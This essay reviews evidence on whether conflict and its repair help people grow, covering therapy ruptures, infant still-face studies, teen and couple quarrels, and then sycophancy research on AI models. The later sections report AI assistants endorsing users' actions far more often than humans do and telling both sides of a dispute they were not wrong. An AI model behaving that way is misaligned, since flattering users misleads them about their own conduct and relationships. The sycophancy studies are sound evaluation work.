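The correlation of 0.29 suggests that people do better in therapy when ruptures are repaired than when they are not, but they might do better still with no rupture at all. Critics of AI companions therefore need evidence that people who go through friction and repair it end up better off than people who had little friction to begin with.

Summaries of the research sometimes differ on what repaired ruptures were compared with. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) describes the larger meta-analysis as comparing them with "unresolved ruptures or no ruptures", and suggests that resolving a rupture may help clients more than never having one. The abstract by Eubanks, Muran and Safran mentions only unrepaired ruptures as the comparison.

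A few studies do separate all three groups. The largest is a doctoral dissertation, Luebcke (2020), in *Therapeutic rupture repair in treatment of military adolescents*, which covers 5,640 teenagers who received counselling on American military bases. They rated their well-being from 0 to 40 at each session, and a fall of at least one point in their rating of the alliance counted as a rupture. Subtracting each group's gain from its final score gives its starting score:

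| Group | Teenagers | Well-being at first session | Well-being at last session | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rupture | 2,885 | 27.2 | 34.5 | 7.3 |
| Repaired rupture | 1,416 | 24.1 | 34.0 | 9.9 |
| Unrepaired rupture | 1,339 | 24.9 | 32.2 | 7.3 |

Teenagers with repaired ruptures gained the most, which could support the case for friction, but those with no ruptures had slightly higher final scores. The teenagers with repaired ruptures also started about three points lower than those without ruptures, so they had more room to improve, and people who enter counselling at a low point tend to recover somewhat whatever happens there. Their larger gain is therefore weak evidence that the ruptures helped.

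The comparison between repaired and unrepaired ruptures looks fairer, because the two groups started at similar levels. But teenagers with repaired ruptures attended an average of 12.3 sessions, against 8.6 for those with unrepaired ones. A teenager who quit after a bad session had no later rating that could show a recovery, so they were counted in the unrepaired group. Part of the apparent benefit of repair may therefore come from staying in counselling.

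Two studies of adults had somewhat different results. *Effects of alliance ruptures and repairs on outcomes* (Humer, Schramm and colleagues, 2021) followed 254 patients with chronic depression for up to two years after treatment. Those with unrepaired ruptures remained more depressed, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Patients with repaired ruptures did not do detectably better than those without ruptures. Among 605 primary-care treatments, the largest sample in Muran's table, patients with repaired ruptures did better than those without ruptures, but only in longer treatments. This finding is the critics' best support in the therapy research. People in longer treatments may have more time to benefit from a repair, or they may be the ones who were willing to stay after a disagreement.

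All of these studies compare different people. *Session-to-Session Effects of Alliance Ruptures in Outpatient CBT* (Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, 2018) instead compares the same people at different times, which removes the influence of stable traits such as personality. It uses ratings from 1,210 patients and 147 therapists at a German clinic. After sessions with a rupture, patients tended to have worse symptoms and a weaker alliance at the next session than usual for them. Patients' ratings of how far the rupture had been resolved by the end of the session made no difference to how they were doing at the next one.

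This result counts against the idea that repair itself produces improvement, at least from one session to the next. Slower effects are still possible, since a patient who learns to object without leaving might take months to try it with her friends. The therapists were also still in training and practised CBT, which doesn't rely mainly on working through ruptures. The alliance suffered less when both therapist and patient had noticed the rupture than when only one had, but the patient's symptoms were worse.

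Taken at face value, the studies suggest that unrepaired ruptures are a bad sign and that repair limits the damage. They give only slight support to the stronger idea that a repaired rupture leaves people better off than a calm relationship would have. If repair only limits damage, someone who avoided all friction would lose nothing, but few people can avoid it all. The woman will eventually fall out with somebody, however much she talks to an assistant, and knowing how to mend the quarrel will then be useful.

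### Clients who need the work and clients who don't

Averages may also hide a benefit to some people. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, propose that therapists assess at the start of treatment how a client usually copes with ruptures in relationships. Clients who can be close to others without giving up their own needs would get no special repair work, because they will have few ruptures and can mend them by clearing up a misunderstanding. Clients who manage relationships but struggle with either closeness or independence would get some repair work alongside another treatment. Repair would be the main treatment for people with severe difficulties, who may distrust the therapist's goodwill from the first session.

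This would explain the small average effects, since a study that mixed the three kinds of client would dilute any benefit to those who needed the work. But Zilcha-Mano and Muran say that nobody has tested the scheme directly, and it does not obviously fit the finding that repair training worked better with fewer personality-disordered patients. If they are right, the critics' first premise holds only for some people. A woman who agrees and then disappears can learn something from a repaired rupture, but a friend who has always said what she thinks may learn very little.

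### The case for acceptance

Another tradition holds that people change because someone understands and accepts them, and that friction is at best a by-product. This is an old argument among psychoanalysts. Heinz Kohut thought that small children develop through "optimal frustration". A parent who usually soothes a child, but sometimes comes late or misjudges what is wrong, causes frustration that the child can bear, and the child gradually learns to soothe himself. Kohut believed that a therapist's small failures of understanding could work the same way if the therapist recognised them. The idea resembles the inverted U that Zohar and colleagues propose for friction, and it is hard to test for the same reason.

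Howard Bacal, another psychoanalyst, replied in 1985 that patients were helped by optimal responsiveness rather than frustration. By this he meant whatever response from the therapist is most useful to a particular patient at a particular moment. If a therapist misunderstood a patient, noticed and corrected the mistake, Kohut would say the patient needed both the lapse and the understanding that followed, while Bacal would say the understanding was what helped and the patient would have been no worse off if it had come at once.

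If Kohut is right, clients with repaired ruptures should do better than clients who felt understood throughout, and if Bacal is right, they should do about equally well. The comparisons with unruptured treatments fit Bacal rather better, apart from the advantage of repaired ruptures in longer treatments. But they are a rough test, because a client whose scores on an alliance questionnaire stay steady may not have felt understood and may, like Liz, have been taking care not to disappoint.

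Research on positive regard bears on the same question. Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, used the term for a therapist's warmth towards a client and acceptance of her as a person, whatever she says or does. A 2018 meta-analysis of 64 studies by Farber, Suzuki and Lynch found that clients whose therapists showed more positive regard had somewhat better outcomes (g = 0.28, or an r of about 0.14). This correlation is smaller than the r of 0.29 for repair, but we can't tell from the two figures which theory is right, because the first comes from comparing more regard with less and the second from comparing mended ruptures with unmended ones. Improvement may also be a cause of both regard and repair, since clients who improve may be easier to like and get on with.

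Repair and acceptance also overlap in practice. Safran and colleagues advise therapists to respond to complaints without defensiveness, take responsibility for their part and validate clients for raising a difficult subject. In one of their examples of repair, a therapist stops challenging a client's way of thinking and validates the client's experience instead. Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) asked experts how to handle a rupture. The experts generally rated attempts to change the client's patterns as less effective during the rupture, but effective in later sessions. Even a therapist who values friction might therefore start with acceptance and wait until later to challenge the client.

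A therapist can accept a client without agreeing with her. The woman's therapist accepted her, including her shame, without saying that her friend had no reason to be disappointed. The response Bacal considered most useful could sometimes be unwelcome. So if acceptance alone turned out to be what helps people grow, critics would lose their argument that friction is necessary, but this would give little support to an assistant that endorses whatever the woman says.

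The best-known evidence against confrontation comes from the treatment of drinking problems, where counsellors long believed they had to break down a client's denial. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up with a confrontational counsellor, the same check-up with an empathic, client-centred one, or a waiting list. Confrontation here means that the counsellor challenged the client, whereas in the rupture studies the client usually attacks. The confrontational style provoked more resistance. The two styles did not differ overall in their effect on drinking, but the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client drank a year later (r = 0.65).

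With so few people, that correlation is imprecise, and we can't tell which way the causation runs because counsellors may have argued most with the clients who were least willing to change. Critics can also fairly object that this was friction without repair. Still, the study suggests that simply making an assistant blunter could backfire. If it told the woman that she was making excuses, she might look for more ways to justify herself.

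## Checking whether conflict helps children, friends and couples

A best friend may get jealous and a husband may want to spend money differently, whereas a therapist asks for nothing back. Quarrels with friends and spouses are therefore closer than conflicts with a therapist to the kind that critics of AI companions want people to keep having. Psychologists have filmed such quarrels since the 1970s and have sometimes followed up with the same people months or years later. They have also filmed mothers and babies, who cannot quarrel but do lose and regain their connection with each other.

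### Infants who lose contact and regain it

The developmental psychologist Ed Tronick devised the still-face procedure. In its standard form, described in *A two-person neuroscience perspective on parent-infant dyadic expansion of consciousness* (Procissi, Capelli and colleagues, 2026), a mother plays face to face with her baby for two minutes, keeps her face blank and does not respond for two minutes, then plays again. While her face is blank, babies smile less, fuss more and try to regain her attention. *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges*, which used a large sample, found that babies as young as three months vocalised more when their mothers stopped responding, and kept up or increased their vocalising when the mothers resumed playing.

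Because the researcher decides when the mother stops responding, the procedure can show that losing contact upsets babies, but not that it benefits them. The idea that babies benefit comes from Tronick's account of ordinary play. Tronick and Cohn (1989) filmed 54 mother-baby pairs, 18 each at three, six and nine months, and measured how often both did the same thing at once and how far each adjusted to the other. Coordination increased with age, but the pairs were coordinated for only a small part of the time. A mismatch can be as slight as a mother grinning at a baby who has just looked away. Tronick thinks that by going through thousands of these small stresses, babies learn that bad moments end and that they can help to end them.

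Later studies fit this account but don't establish it. The systematic review *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance* reports that depressed mothers and their babies repair mismatches less often and more slowly than other pairs. It also describes a study that measured vagal tone, an index of how the nervous system regulates the heart. Babies whose vagal tone adjusted well to the still face had repaired mismatches with their mothers about every six seconds during the play beforehand, compared with every ten seconds for the other babies. Frequent repair may have taught these babies to cope with stress, but babies who already cope well may also make repair easier.

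Müller, Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels*, followed 58 mother-infant pairs for longer. When the babies were three to eight months old, the researchers timed how long each pair took to enjoy each other again after the still face. When the children were one to two years old, they briefly separated them from their mothers and watched the reunions, a standard way of judging whether a child is securely attached. Pairs whose children were later insecurely attached had been 48 per cent less likely to make this earlier repair. Müller and colleagues call their analyses exploratory, and 22 of the mothers had anxiety disorders, which themselves predicted insecure attachment. Other attempts to link early interaction with attachment have had mixed results. *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions*,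 a 2025 review, describes one team that found no relation between mothers' early behaviour and later attachment, and another that found disorganised attachment was more common among the children of less sensitive mothers.

Like most of the therapy research, these studies compare good repair with poor repair, not with very little friction. Müller and colleagues cite one study that comes closer to comparing good repair with very little friction. Babies whose mothers coordinated with them moderately were more likely to become securely attached than babies whose mothers coordinated with them very little or very closely. This gives some support to the inverted U that Zohar and colleagues propose. But a mother who follows her baby's every movement may do so because she is anxious, and her anxiety, rather than the lack of mismatches, could explain the less secure attachment.

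Tronick co-wrote the review by Procissi and colleagues, which says that his model has received limited empirical investigation. Applying the model to adults adds further uncertainty, because adults, unlike babies, don't usually depend on someone else to calm them. A mismatch also involves no wrongdoing. An assistant that misreads a question and gets it right on the second attempt provides a mismatch and a repair, but this is hardly the friction that critics think users are missing.

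### Friends and teenagers

Friendship is often the first relationship that a child can lose by behaving badly. Willard Hartup, Brett Laursen and colleagues watched quarrels in a nursery school and reported in 1988 that friends quarrelled about as often as other children who played together, but less heatedly, and were more likely to carry on playing afterwards. Children who want the game to continue have a reason to settle the argument. Laursen later pooled studies of how young people end quarrels with one another, and found that small children mostly rely on coercion while adolescents negotiate more. They may learn to negotiate by quarrelling, but their language and self-control improve over the same years, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much the practice contributed.

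Adams and Laursen tested the value of conflict more directly in *The Correlates of Conflict* (2007) by asking several hundred American teenagers about their disagreements with parents and friends. Among teenagers with good relationships, those who reported a moderate amount of conflict were doing as well as those who reported hardly any, and in some respects better. Among teenagers with poor relationships, those who reported more conflict also had more problems. The value of conflict therefore seems to depend on the quality of the relationship. But the teenagers described their conflicts and their problems at the same time, so the study can't show which led to which. A teenager who reports no disagreements may be withdrawn, or may have stopped telling anyone what she thinks.

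In *Predictors of Susceptibility to Peer Influence Regarding Substance Use in Adolescence* (2012), Joseph Allen and colleagues filmed more than 150 teenagers discussing a disagreement with their mothers, on subjects such as money, grades and household rules. They later asked the teenagers and their friends about alcohol and drugs. Teenagers who had argued their case with reasons, rather than giving in or using pressure and insults, were less likely to follow a friend into drinking or drug use. Teenagers with warm, supportive mothers also resisted their friends' influence better.

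The study is popular with people who think that children should learn to argue at home. Its explanation is plausible, because a girl who has told her mother why the curfew is unfair has practised holding an opinion against someone whose approval she wants. But she may have been articulate and confident in every setting before she ever argued about curfews. The study measured how children argued rather than how often, so it gives parents no reason to start more arguments.

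Conflict at home can look much worse in studies that measure only whether it happens. Loke and Mak (2013), in *Family Process and Peer Influences on Substance Use by Adolescents*, surveyed 805 secondary-school students and found that those who had conflicts with their parents were more likely to drink, with an odds ratio of 1.42. At that ratio, if 30 in every 100 students without such conflicts drank, about 38 in every 100 with them would. Drinking may well have caused some of the conflicts. The two studies are compatible, since a teenager who reasons with her mother and one whose father shouts at her every night would both report conflicts with their parents.

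### Couples whose quarrels seemed to help

The best-known evidence that quarrelling can help adults comes from Gottman and Krokoff (1989), in *Marital Interaction and Satisfaction*. They filmed 25 married couples from Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, for 15 minutes each as the couple discussed a continuing disagreement. Coders classified what each spouse said and did, and three years later the couples answered the same questions about their satisfaction with the marriage. Some of the correlations changed sign between the two occasions:

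| Behaviour in the discussion | Husband's satisfaction then | Wife's satisfaction then | Change in husband's | Change in wife's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband disagrees and criticises | −0.67 | −0.64 | +0.50 | +0.44 |
| Wife disagrees and criticises | −0.49 | −0.51 | +0.19 | +0.43 |
| Wife complies | +0.18 | +0.30 | −0.38 | −0.46 |
| Husband withdraws | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.36 | −0.23 |

Gottman and Krokoff found that couples who argued openly were unhappier when filmed but tended to become happier over the next three years. Marriages in which the wife went along with her husband tended to get worse. The pattern was the same for disagreement in a neutral tone of voice, so the apparent benefit did not depend on anger. The researchers speculated that couples who avoid all conflict never gain the confidence that they can survive it. Critics say much the same about people who take their troubles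 to an AI companion.

In *Does marital agony precede marital ecstasy?* (1990), Woody and Costanzo replied that the result was probably a statistical artefact. Suppose researchers film a couple during a bad month, when the two argue fiercely and report low satisfaction. Three years later their satisfaction is back to normal, so their arguing seems to have predicted an improvement that would have happened anyway. Gottman and Krokoff had made this more likely by choosing couples who were very happy or very unhappy, since people with extreme scores tend to have less extreme ones the next time. They had also measured change by subtracting the first score from the second, which does not allow for where each couple started.

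Gottman and Krokoff defended themselves in a reply called *Complex Statistics Are Not Always Clearer Than Simple Statistics*. Their original paper had already reported that in the Champaign-Urbana couples, simple change scores correlated at 0.97 with scores adjusted for the starting point. By a rough calculation, this implies a correlation of about 0.24 in size between starting satisfaction and later change (the square root of 1 − 0.97²). The correlation was presumably negative, because unhappy couples had more room to recover. If arguing had no effect and was only a sign of unhappiness, the husband's disagreement and criticism, which correlated at −0.67 with his starting satisfaction, would correlate with his later improvement at about 0.16 (−0.67 × −0.24). The observed correlation was 0.50, so recovery from a bad patch probably does not explain all of it.

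The paper's claim that wives' anger and contempt predict improvement has much weaker support. It also relies on 30 couples from Bloomington, Indiana, in whom the two kinds of change score correlated at only 0.68. The same reasoning implies a correlation of about −0.73 between starting satisfaction and change in that sample. Across both samples, wives' contempt correlated at −0.48 with their satisfaction at the time and at 0.27 with later improvement. The artefact alone could produce a correlation with improvement of about 0.12 to 0.35, depending on which sample is used to estimate it.

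The study also has weaknesses that no adjustment can fix. Its results on change come from only 23 couples from Champaign-Urbana, and the researchers calculated 40 correlations with change from this one set of codes. They also left out two couples who had divorced, so if fierce arguments helped to end those marriages, the results would not reflect that harm.

Johnson, Lavner and colleagues (2021) used far more data in *Within-Couple Associations Between Communication and Relationship Satisfaction Over Time*, drawing on three studies that each questioned couples five times. The studies questioned 316 unmarried American couples every four months, and 365 Swiss and 3,405 German couples every year. Like Rubel and colleagues in their therapy study, they compared each couple with itself at other times. When partners criticised, insulted or ignored each other more than usual, they were also less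 satisfied than usual. The correlation between women's own behaviour of this kind and their satisfaction was between −0.39 and −0.62 in the American study and just under −0.2 in the German one.

Most of the links between negative communication and satisfaction at the following survey were close to zero, and nearly all the statistically significant ones pointed to a decline. Only one, among Swiss men, pointed to an improvement. If fighting generally improved relationships within a few months or a year, these studies should have found signs of it. But their scores for negative communication combine shouting and insults with silence and refusal to talk, and Gottman and Krokoff argued that open disagreement and withdrawal lead to opposite outcomes. Johnson and colleagues' results therefore give good reason to doubt that fighting helps in general, but they don't show whether speaking plainly does.

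### Asking a partner to change

Overall and colleagues studied plain speaking in *Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships* (2009). They filmed 61 couples trying to change something about each other, then asked them every three months for a year whether the change had happened. They sorted what people said as positive or negative, and as direct or indirect. If the friend who lost the holiday said "Please tell me sooner next time", she would be direct and positive. "You let people down and then explain why it was reasonable" would be direct and negative. Joking that it would probably have rained anyway, and hoping the woman took the hint, would be positive but indirect.

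Right after the discussion, the couples thought that directness had not worked very well and that the gentle, indirect approach had. Over the following year, the direct approaches predicted more change, as reported by the partners who had been asked to change, and the indirect one predicted none. Judging the conversations by how they felt at the time would therefore have favored the approach that predicted no change. The on-the-spot ratings that developers use to train assistants have the same weakness.

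This is also one of the few studies to measure something like growth, such as whether people had become more punctual or considerate. Its sample is small, though, and people may make direct requests mainly when they expect their partners to listen. *The roles of self-regulation and partner regulation on romantic relationship quality* found less support for direct requests. Among 114 Australian couples, people who managed their own behaviour well had better relationships, as did their partners, but constructive efforts to change a partner made no difference to either person's relationship quality. The study did not track whether requested changes came about, so it may have missed benefits that take months to appear.

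*When "Negative" Behaviors Are Positive* (McNulty and Russell, 2010) examines when harsher behaviour helps a marriage. According to Live Science's *Tough Love*, McNulty's studies followed 72 newlywed couples for five years and another 135 for one year. In couples with minor problems, spouses who blamed, gave orders or rejected what the other said lost satisfaction faster. In couples with severe problems, satisfaction held up better among spouses who behaved this way, apparently because it forced the couple to deal with the problem. Hints and sarcasm had no such benefit. McNulty told Live Science that people whose partners rarely behave badly do better to overlook it, even when the partner deserves to be held accountable.

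Kindness had drawbacks when problems were severe. Association for Psychological Science's *Can negativity save a failing marriage?* describes McNulty's finding that spouses who benevolently look for excuses can overlook important problems and leave them unresolved. McNulty similarly found that forgiveness went with stable satisfaction when problems were small and infrequent, but not when they were frequent and serious. The friend could reasonably let the cancelled holiday pass if it was the woman's first lapse in ten years, but if it was her fifth, a complaint would probably do the friendship more good than another excuse, whether that excuse came from the friend or from an assistant.

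People also need some reason to accept a complaint, and being harsh on themselves may not provide it. Good Medicine, a clinician's blog, quotes the abstract of a set of studies in which more self-compassionate women were also more motivated to correct their mistakes in relationships. The woman might find it easier to ring her friend if she didn't think the call would prove she was a bad person. An assistant that eased that fear could be useful, provided it didn't also persuade her that she had nothing to apologise for.

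### When conflict is productive

Overall and McNulty (2017), in *What Type of Communication during Conflict is Beneficial for Intimate Relationships?*, argue that nobody can say what good communication is without knowing how direct it is, whether it opposes or cooperates with the other person, and what situation the couple is in. Together with the research on children, their review suggests four conditions:

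| | Conflict tends to go with improvement when | Conflict tends to go with damage when |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | It is serious, and the other person can do something about it | It is trivial, or nobody can change it |
| The manner | Someone says plainly what is wrong and what they want | People hint, sneer, sulk or refuse to talk |
| The bond | Both people are secure enough to hear a complaint | The relationship is already hostile, or one person feels threatened |
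| The aftermath | The problem shrinks and the two are on good terms again | The same quarrel keeps coming back, or one of them gives up |

The evidence behind this table is fairly consistent that withdrawal is a bad sign. It is less clear that contempt is always harmful, because blame and rejection sometimes accompanied better outcomes in McNulty and Russell's couples. But those couples had severe problems, and the benefit probably came from somebody raising the problem at all. Results from Overall and colleagues suggest that a plain request would have been enough.

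Warmth during disagreements seems to matter more to couples than skill at solving problems. *Problem-solving skills and affective expressions as predictors of change in marital satisfaction* (2005) surveyed 172 newlywed couples eight times over four years. Couples who handled problems badly and with little affection or humour became dissatisfied especially quickly, but those who handled problems just as badly but warmly were largely protected. The paper also describes an earlier comparison in which happy and distressed couples disagreed in a neutral tone equally often, but distressed couples were on average ten times more likely to disagree in a hostile tone. Counting disagreements would therefore miss most of the difference between a good marriage and a bad one, and it might miss as much when used to judge an AI assistant.

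A good relationship may even make up for a nasty argument. Baylor University's *Happy Couples Can Get a Big Resolution to a Big Fight* describes a study by Keith Sanford in which 734 people recalled a recent conflict and rated how upset they had been at its worst. People in happy relationships could reach a big resolution after a big fight, despite mean talk. But participants answered all the questions in a single questionnaire, and people who are happy with their partners now may remember a past conflict as better resolved than it was.

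Circumstances outside the relationship matter too. McNulty and colleagues (2021) found that the effects of spouses' behaviour on later satisfaction depended on how much stress both spouses were under. The complaint about the holiday might go well on a quiet Sunday and badly in the week the woman loses her job, and a friend who knows her can choose when to raise it.

None of this applies to people who are afraid of each other. In the New Zealand Herald, Overall said that couples who air their problems have stronger relationships over time than those who suppress them. The newspaper also reports that the researchers know some of their couples are physically aggressive at home, although they never see it in the laboratory. Advice to be more direct could be dangerous for someone whose partner will hit them at home.

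### Whether the friction causes the growth

Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Couples may speak plainly because their relationship is strong enough to withstand it. In that case, the strength of the relationship would explain both the open conflict and the good outcome, and couples without it would gain nothing by copying the conflict. Johnson and colleagues used larger samples and better methods and found a smaller apparent benefit, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' premise.

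Researchers have run a few experiments, but mostly to reduce conflict. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a 2026 paper, describes one with first-year college roommates. Some pairs attended a workshop on why excessive blame doesn't work and how to talk to a roommate who behaves badly, and others didn't. Later in the semester, those who attended had less faith in harsh blame. The workshop taught them better ways to complain as well as reasons to blame less, so even if the study had found that the roommates got on better, it would be hard to count as evidence for or against friction.

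Another difficulty is that satisfaction with a marriage differs from skill at apologising, and a contented couple may be no better than anyone else at seeing a stranger's side. Overall and colleagues measured whether people changed a particular habit at their partner's request, and Allen and colleagues measured whether an ability shown with a mother also appeared among friends. These outcomes are closer to what critics mean by growth, and both results favour people who say openly what they think to someone who matters to them. They deserve more weight than Gottman and Krokoff's reversal of signs, but neither shows that the arguments produced the ability.

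A fairer test would hold the practical result constant. Researchers could recruit roommates with real grievances about things like noise or unwashed dishes, and randomly assign half of the pairs to raise each grievance and settle it themselves. The college would fix the same problems for the other half, without the roommates having to discuss them. After a term, everyone would face a complaint from a stranger, and observers who did not know which group each person was in would rate how well they listened and apologised. If the pairs who had argued did better, they would have learned something from the friction, but if both groups did equally well, the benefit of a quarrel would seem to come from fixing the practical problem.

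## Measuring how agreeable an assistant is and what that does to a quarrel

Even if friction helps friends and couples grow, the critics' case holds only if assistants supply little of it. Researchers have measured how often models take the user's side and tested whether people who discuss a quarrel with an AI system still intend to apologise. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as agreement and what they compare the assistant with.

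### Warmth, absence of judgement and agreement

The word "frictionless" covers several behaviours that an assistant can show separately. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists being empathetic, non-judgmental and validating as distinct features of companions. An empathetic companion seems to understand the user's feelings and respond to them, a non-judgmental one is unlikely to criticise or reject her, and a validating one tends to affirm her feelings or point of view. Pets are non-judgmental too, but they can't tell an owner that she was right to cancel a holiday.

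Validation itself covers two things, since an assistant can affirm that the woman is upset without affirming what she did. Only the second is agreement in the sense that matters to a quarrel. Suppose she types that she cancelled the trip and that her friend has gone quiet:

| Reply | Warm? | Judges her? | Takes her side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds miserable. You did what you had to." | Yes | No | Yes |
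| "That sounds miserable. I do think your friend has reason to be hurt." | Yes | No | No |
| "Your decision was correct. No apology is required." | No | No | Yes |
| "You were selfish, and you know it." | No | Yes | No |

Critics object mainly to assistants agreeing with users. Defenders argue that people can tell an assistant things they could tell no one else, which mostly requires the assistant to be warm and not judge them. An assistant that gave the second reply would partly satisfy both sides, much as the invented therapist accepted the woman without agreeing with her.

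### Counting how often a model takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for an AI system's excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. This differs from agreeing with a false factual claim, and it can even involve disagreeing with the user. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model replies that she did what was right for her, the model contradicts her but still affirms her actions.

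The study tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that each of these posters was. The third contained 6,560 statements mentioning harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

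For the first and third sets, GPT-4o labelled each reply as endorsing the user's action, not endorsing it, endorsing it only implicitly, or neutral. The main measure, the action endorsement rate, uses just the first two labels:

endorsement rate = endorsing replies ÷ (endorsing replies + non-endorsing replies)

The preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives the counts for the advice questions, including those for human replies, which came from Reddit comments and professional advice columnists:

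| Who replied | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Implicit or neutral | Endorsement rate | Non-endorsing share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 369 | 574 | 2,046 | 39.1% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 552 | 151 | 2,315 | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1,186 | 119 | 1,711 | 90.9% | 3.9% |

For GPT-5, the rate is 1,186 divided by 1,305, or 90.9 per cent. The rates of all 11 models average 87.4 per cent, 48 percentage points above the human rate.

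The paper's best-known figure, the abstract's report that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", must be in percentage points. Scientific American described a chatbot as 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm a user's view, but applying that ratio to the human rate on the advice questions would put the models at about 58 per cent (39.1 × 1.49), far below their actual rate. The figure is also close to the average of the paper's percentage-point differences for the three sets of prompts, which are 48, 51 and 47. On the advice questions, the models endorsed users' actions about 2.2 times as often as humans did.

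However, the endorsement rate leaves out most replies, because both humans and models usually took no explicit side. Across all replies, GPT-5 endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time and humans 12 per cent, but the two least affirming models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, were roughly level with humans. All 11 models disagreed less often than humans did, explicitly declining to endorse the user's action in 2 to 7 per cent of replies, compared with 19 per cent for humans. Critics complain that assistants disagree too little, and this finding fits that premise better than the headline rate does.

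The labels are also less certain for replies that take no clear side. Two human annotators agreed 84 per cent of the time when choosing between endorsing and not endorsing, but only 49 per cent of the time when using all four labels. A reply such as "Here's how to word the message to your friend" may be neutral or may imply agreement with the user.

In the Reddit test, the models clearly departed from the community's verdicts, but the set of posts can't show whether they favoured users or simply judged badly. Cheng and colleagues had picked posts where the community found the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of clearing the poster was 0 per cent by construction. The models had to reply with a bare verdict, and on average they cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases, about as often as a coin toss would have.

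On the statements about harmful acts, the average endorsement rate was 47 per cent, but models varied widely. DeepSeek endorsed 71 per cent of the acts on which it took a side and Qwen 22 per cent, while Claude and Gemini were both below 30 per cent. Some developers had evidently made their models less willing to approve of harmful acts such as forging signatures, even though the same models seldom disagreed with people asking for ordinary advice.

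### Which humans to compare with

The human rate of 39.1 per cent comes largely from strangers on the internet, who lose nothing by being blunt. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, in a letter to Science titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepted that agreement had affected people in the experiments but questioned their method and interpretation. The blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's point that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not capture how people respond to one another in real life, where they are also likely to be sycophantic.

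Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen third parties with no stake in the dispute because many users expect AI systems to be neutral, and they found similar results with online crowdworkers. They agreed that the people closest to a user might respond differently, but left open whether using them as the baseline would widen or narrow the gap.

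The objection matters a good deal for the woman with the cancelled holiday, because she would be more likely to ring her sister than to post on Reddit. If sisters endorsed 70 per cent of the actions they took a side on, the average gap between people and models would shrink from 48 points to 17. The critics could reply that a sister who sides with her tonight may still ask next week whether she has rung her friend. Counting single replies misses that friction, as well as any call from the injured friend, who would certainly not take the woman's side.

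### Newer models and the apps people use

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). All four developers had released newer models by the end of 2026, so even these results may not describe how the assistants people use today behave.

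Klem and Peters used ELEPHANT, a set of tests that Cheng's group devised. It includes three measures of replies to people whom the Reddit community had found at fault. Validation means affirming the user's perspective or behaviour, indirectness means softening criticism or guidance, and framing means accepting the user's description of the situation without challenge. A kind and honest friend might do the first two, so a high score on either may partly reflect warmth. Cheng and colleagues accept that all three can be appropriate in some contexts.

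The fourth measure, moral sycophancy, isolates agreement better. The researchers give the model a dispute as one party tells it and then, in a separate conversation, the same dispute as the other party would tell it. A model is morally sycophantic if it tells both that they did nothing wrong. The woman would ask whether she was wrong to cancel a trip she couldn't afford, and her friend would ask whether she was wrong to go quiet after losing the holiday she had looked forward to. A morally sycophantic assistant would tell each of them that she had nothing to apologise for.

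This test also deals with the coin-tossing problem, because a random answerer would clear both parties in only about 25 per cent of pairs. DeepSeek did so in 82.3 per cent when Klem and Peters used its developer API, and in 43 per cent when they used its consumer chat interface. Both figures are well above chance, but they don't necessarily show that DeepSeek was telling users what they wanted to hear. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that assistants often know a social situation only through the user's account, and people who judged each account without hearing the other might also clear both tellers fairly often.

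Across the 57,000 replies that Klem and Peters collected, the models were generally more sycophantic in the consumer interface than through the API. DeepSeek's drop in moral sycophancy was an exception. The largest difference had an odds ratio of 7.56. At that ratio, a model that showed a form of sycophancy in 30 of every 100 replies through the API would show it in about 76 of every 100 in the consumer interface. Companies can add hidden instructions, memory and safety filters to the consumer version, and some of these may make it warmer and more accommodating. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96 per cent of which tested models mainly through APIs, so much of the research may have measured a less agreeable product than the one the public uses.

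*SyPS* (2026), which measures how sycophancy changes with how a user words a question, argues that tests with a single neutral prompt may understate the problem, because real users express distress, confidence or a desire for validation. Someone who has just quarrelled with her best friend is unlikely to describe the quarrel neutrally. The choice of test can also change how models rank. According to Klem and Peters, Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least sycophantic of the same models on ELEPHANT.

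In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's analysis of real conversations with its own assistant, Claude, and report that sycophancy occurred most often in relationship advice. They add that users can push a model towards validation over the course of a conversation. The finding about relationship advice strengthens the critics' case more than a high rate in career advice would, because an assistant's disagreement about a relationship could affect whether somebody apologises.

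A low sycophancy score can also mislead, because a model that told everyone they were at fault would score perfectly on posts whose writers were at fault. For this reason, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how often a model is too critical as well as how often it is sycophantic. Anyone judging an assistant should measure both, and include some quarrels in which the user behaved well.

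### What one conversation does to a quarrel

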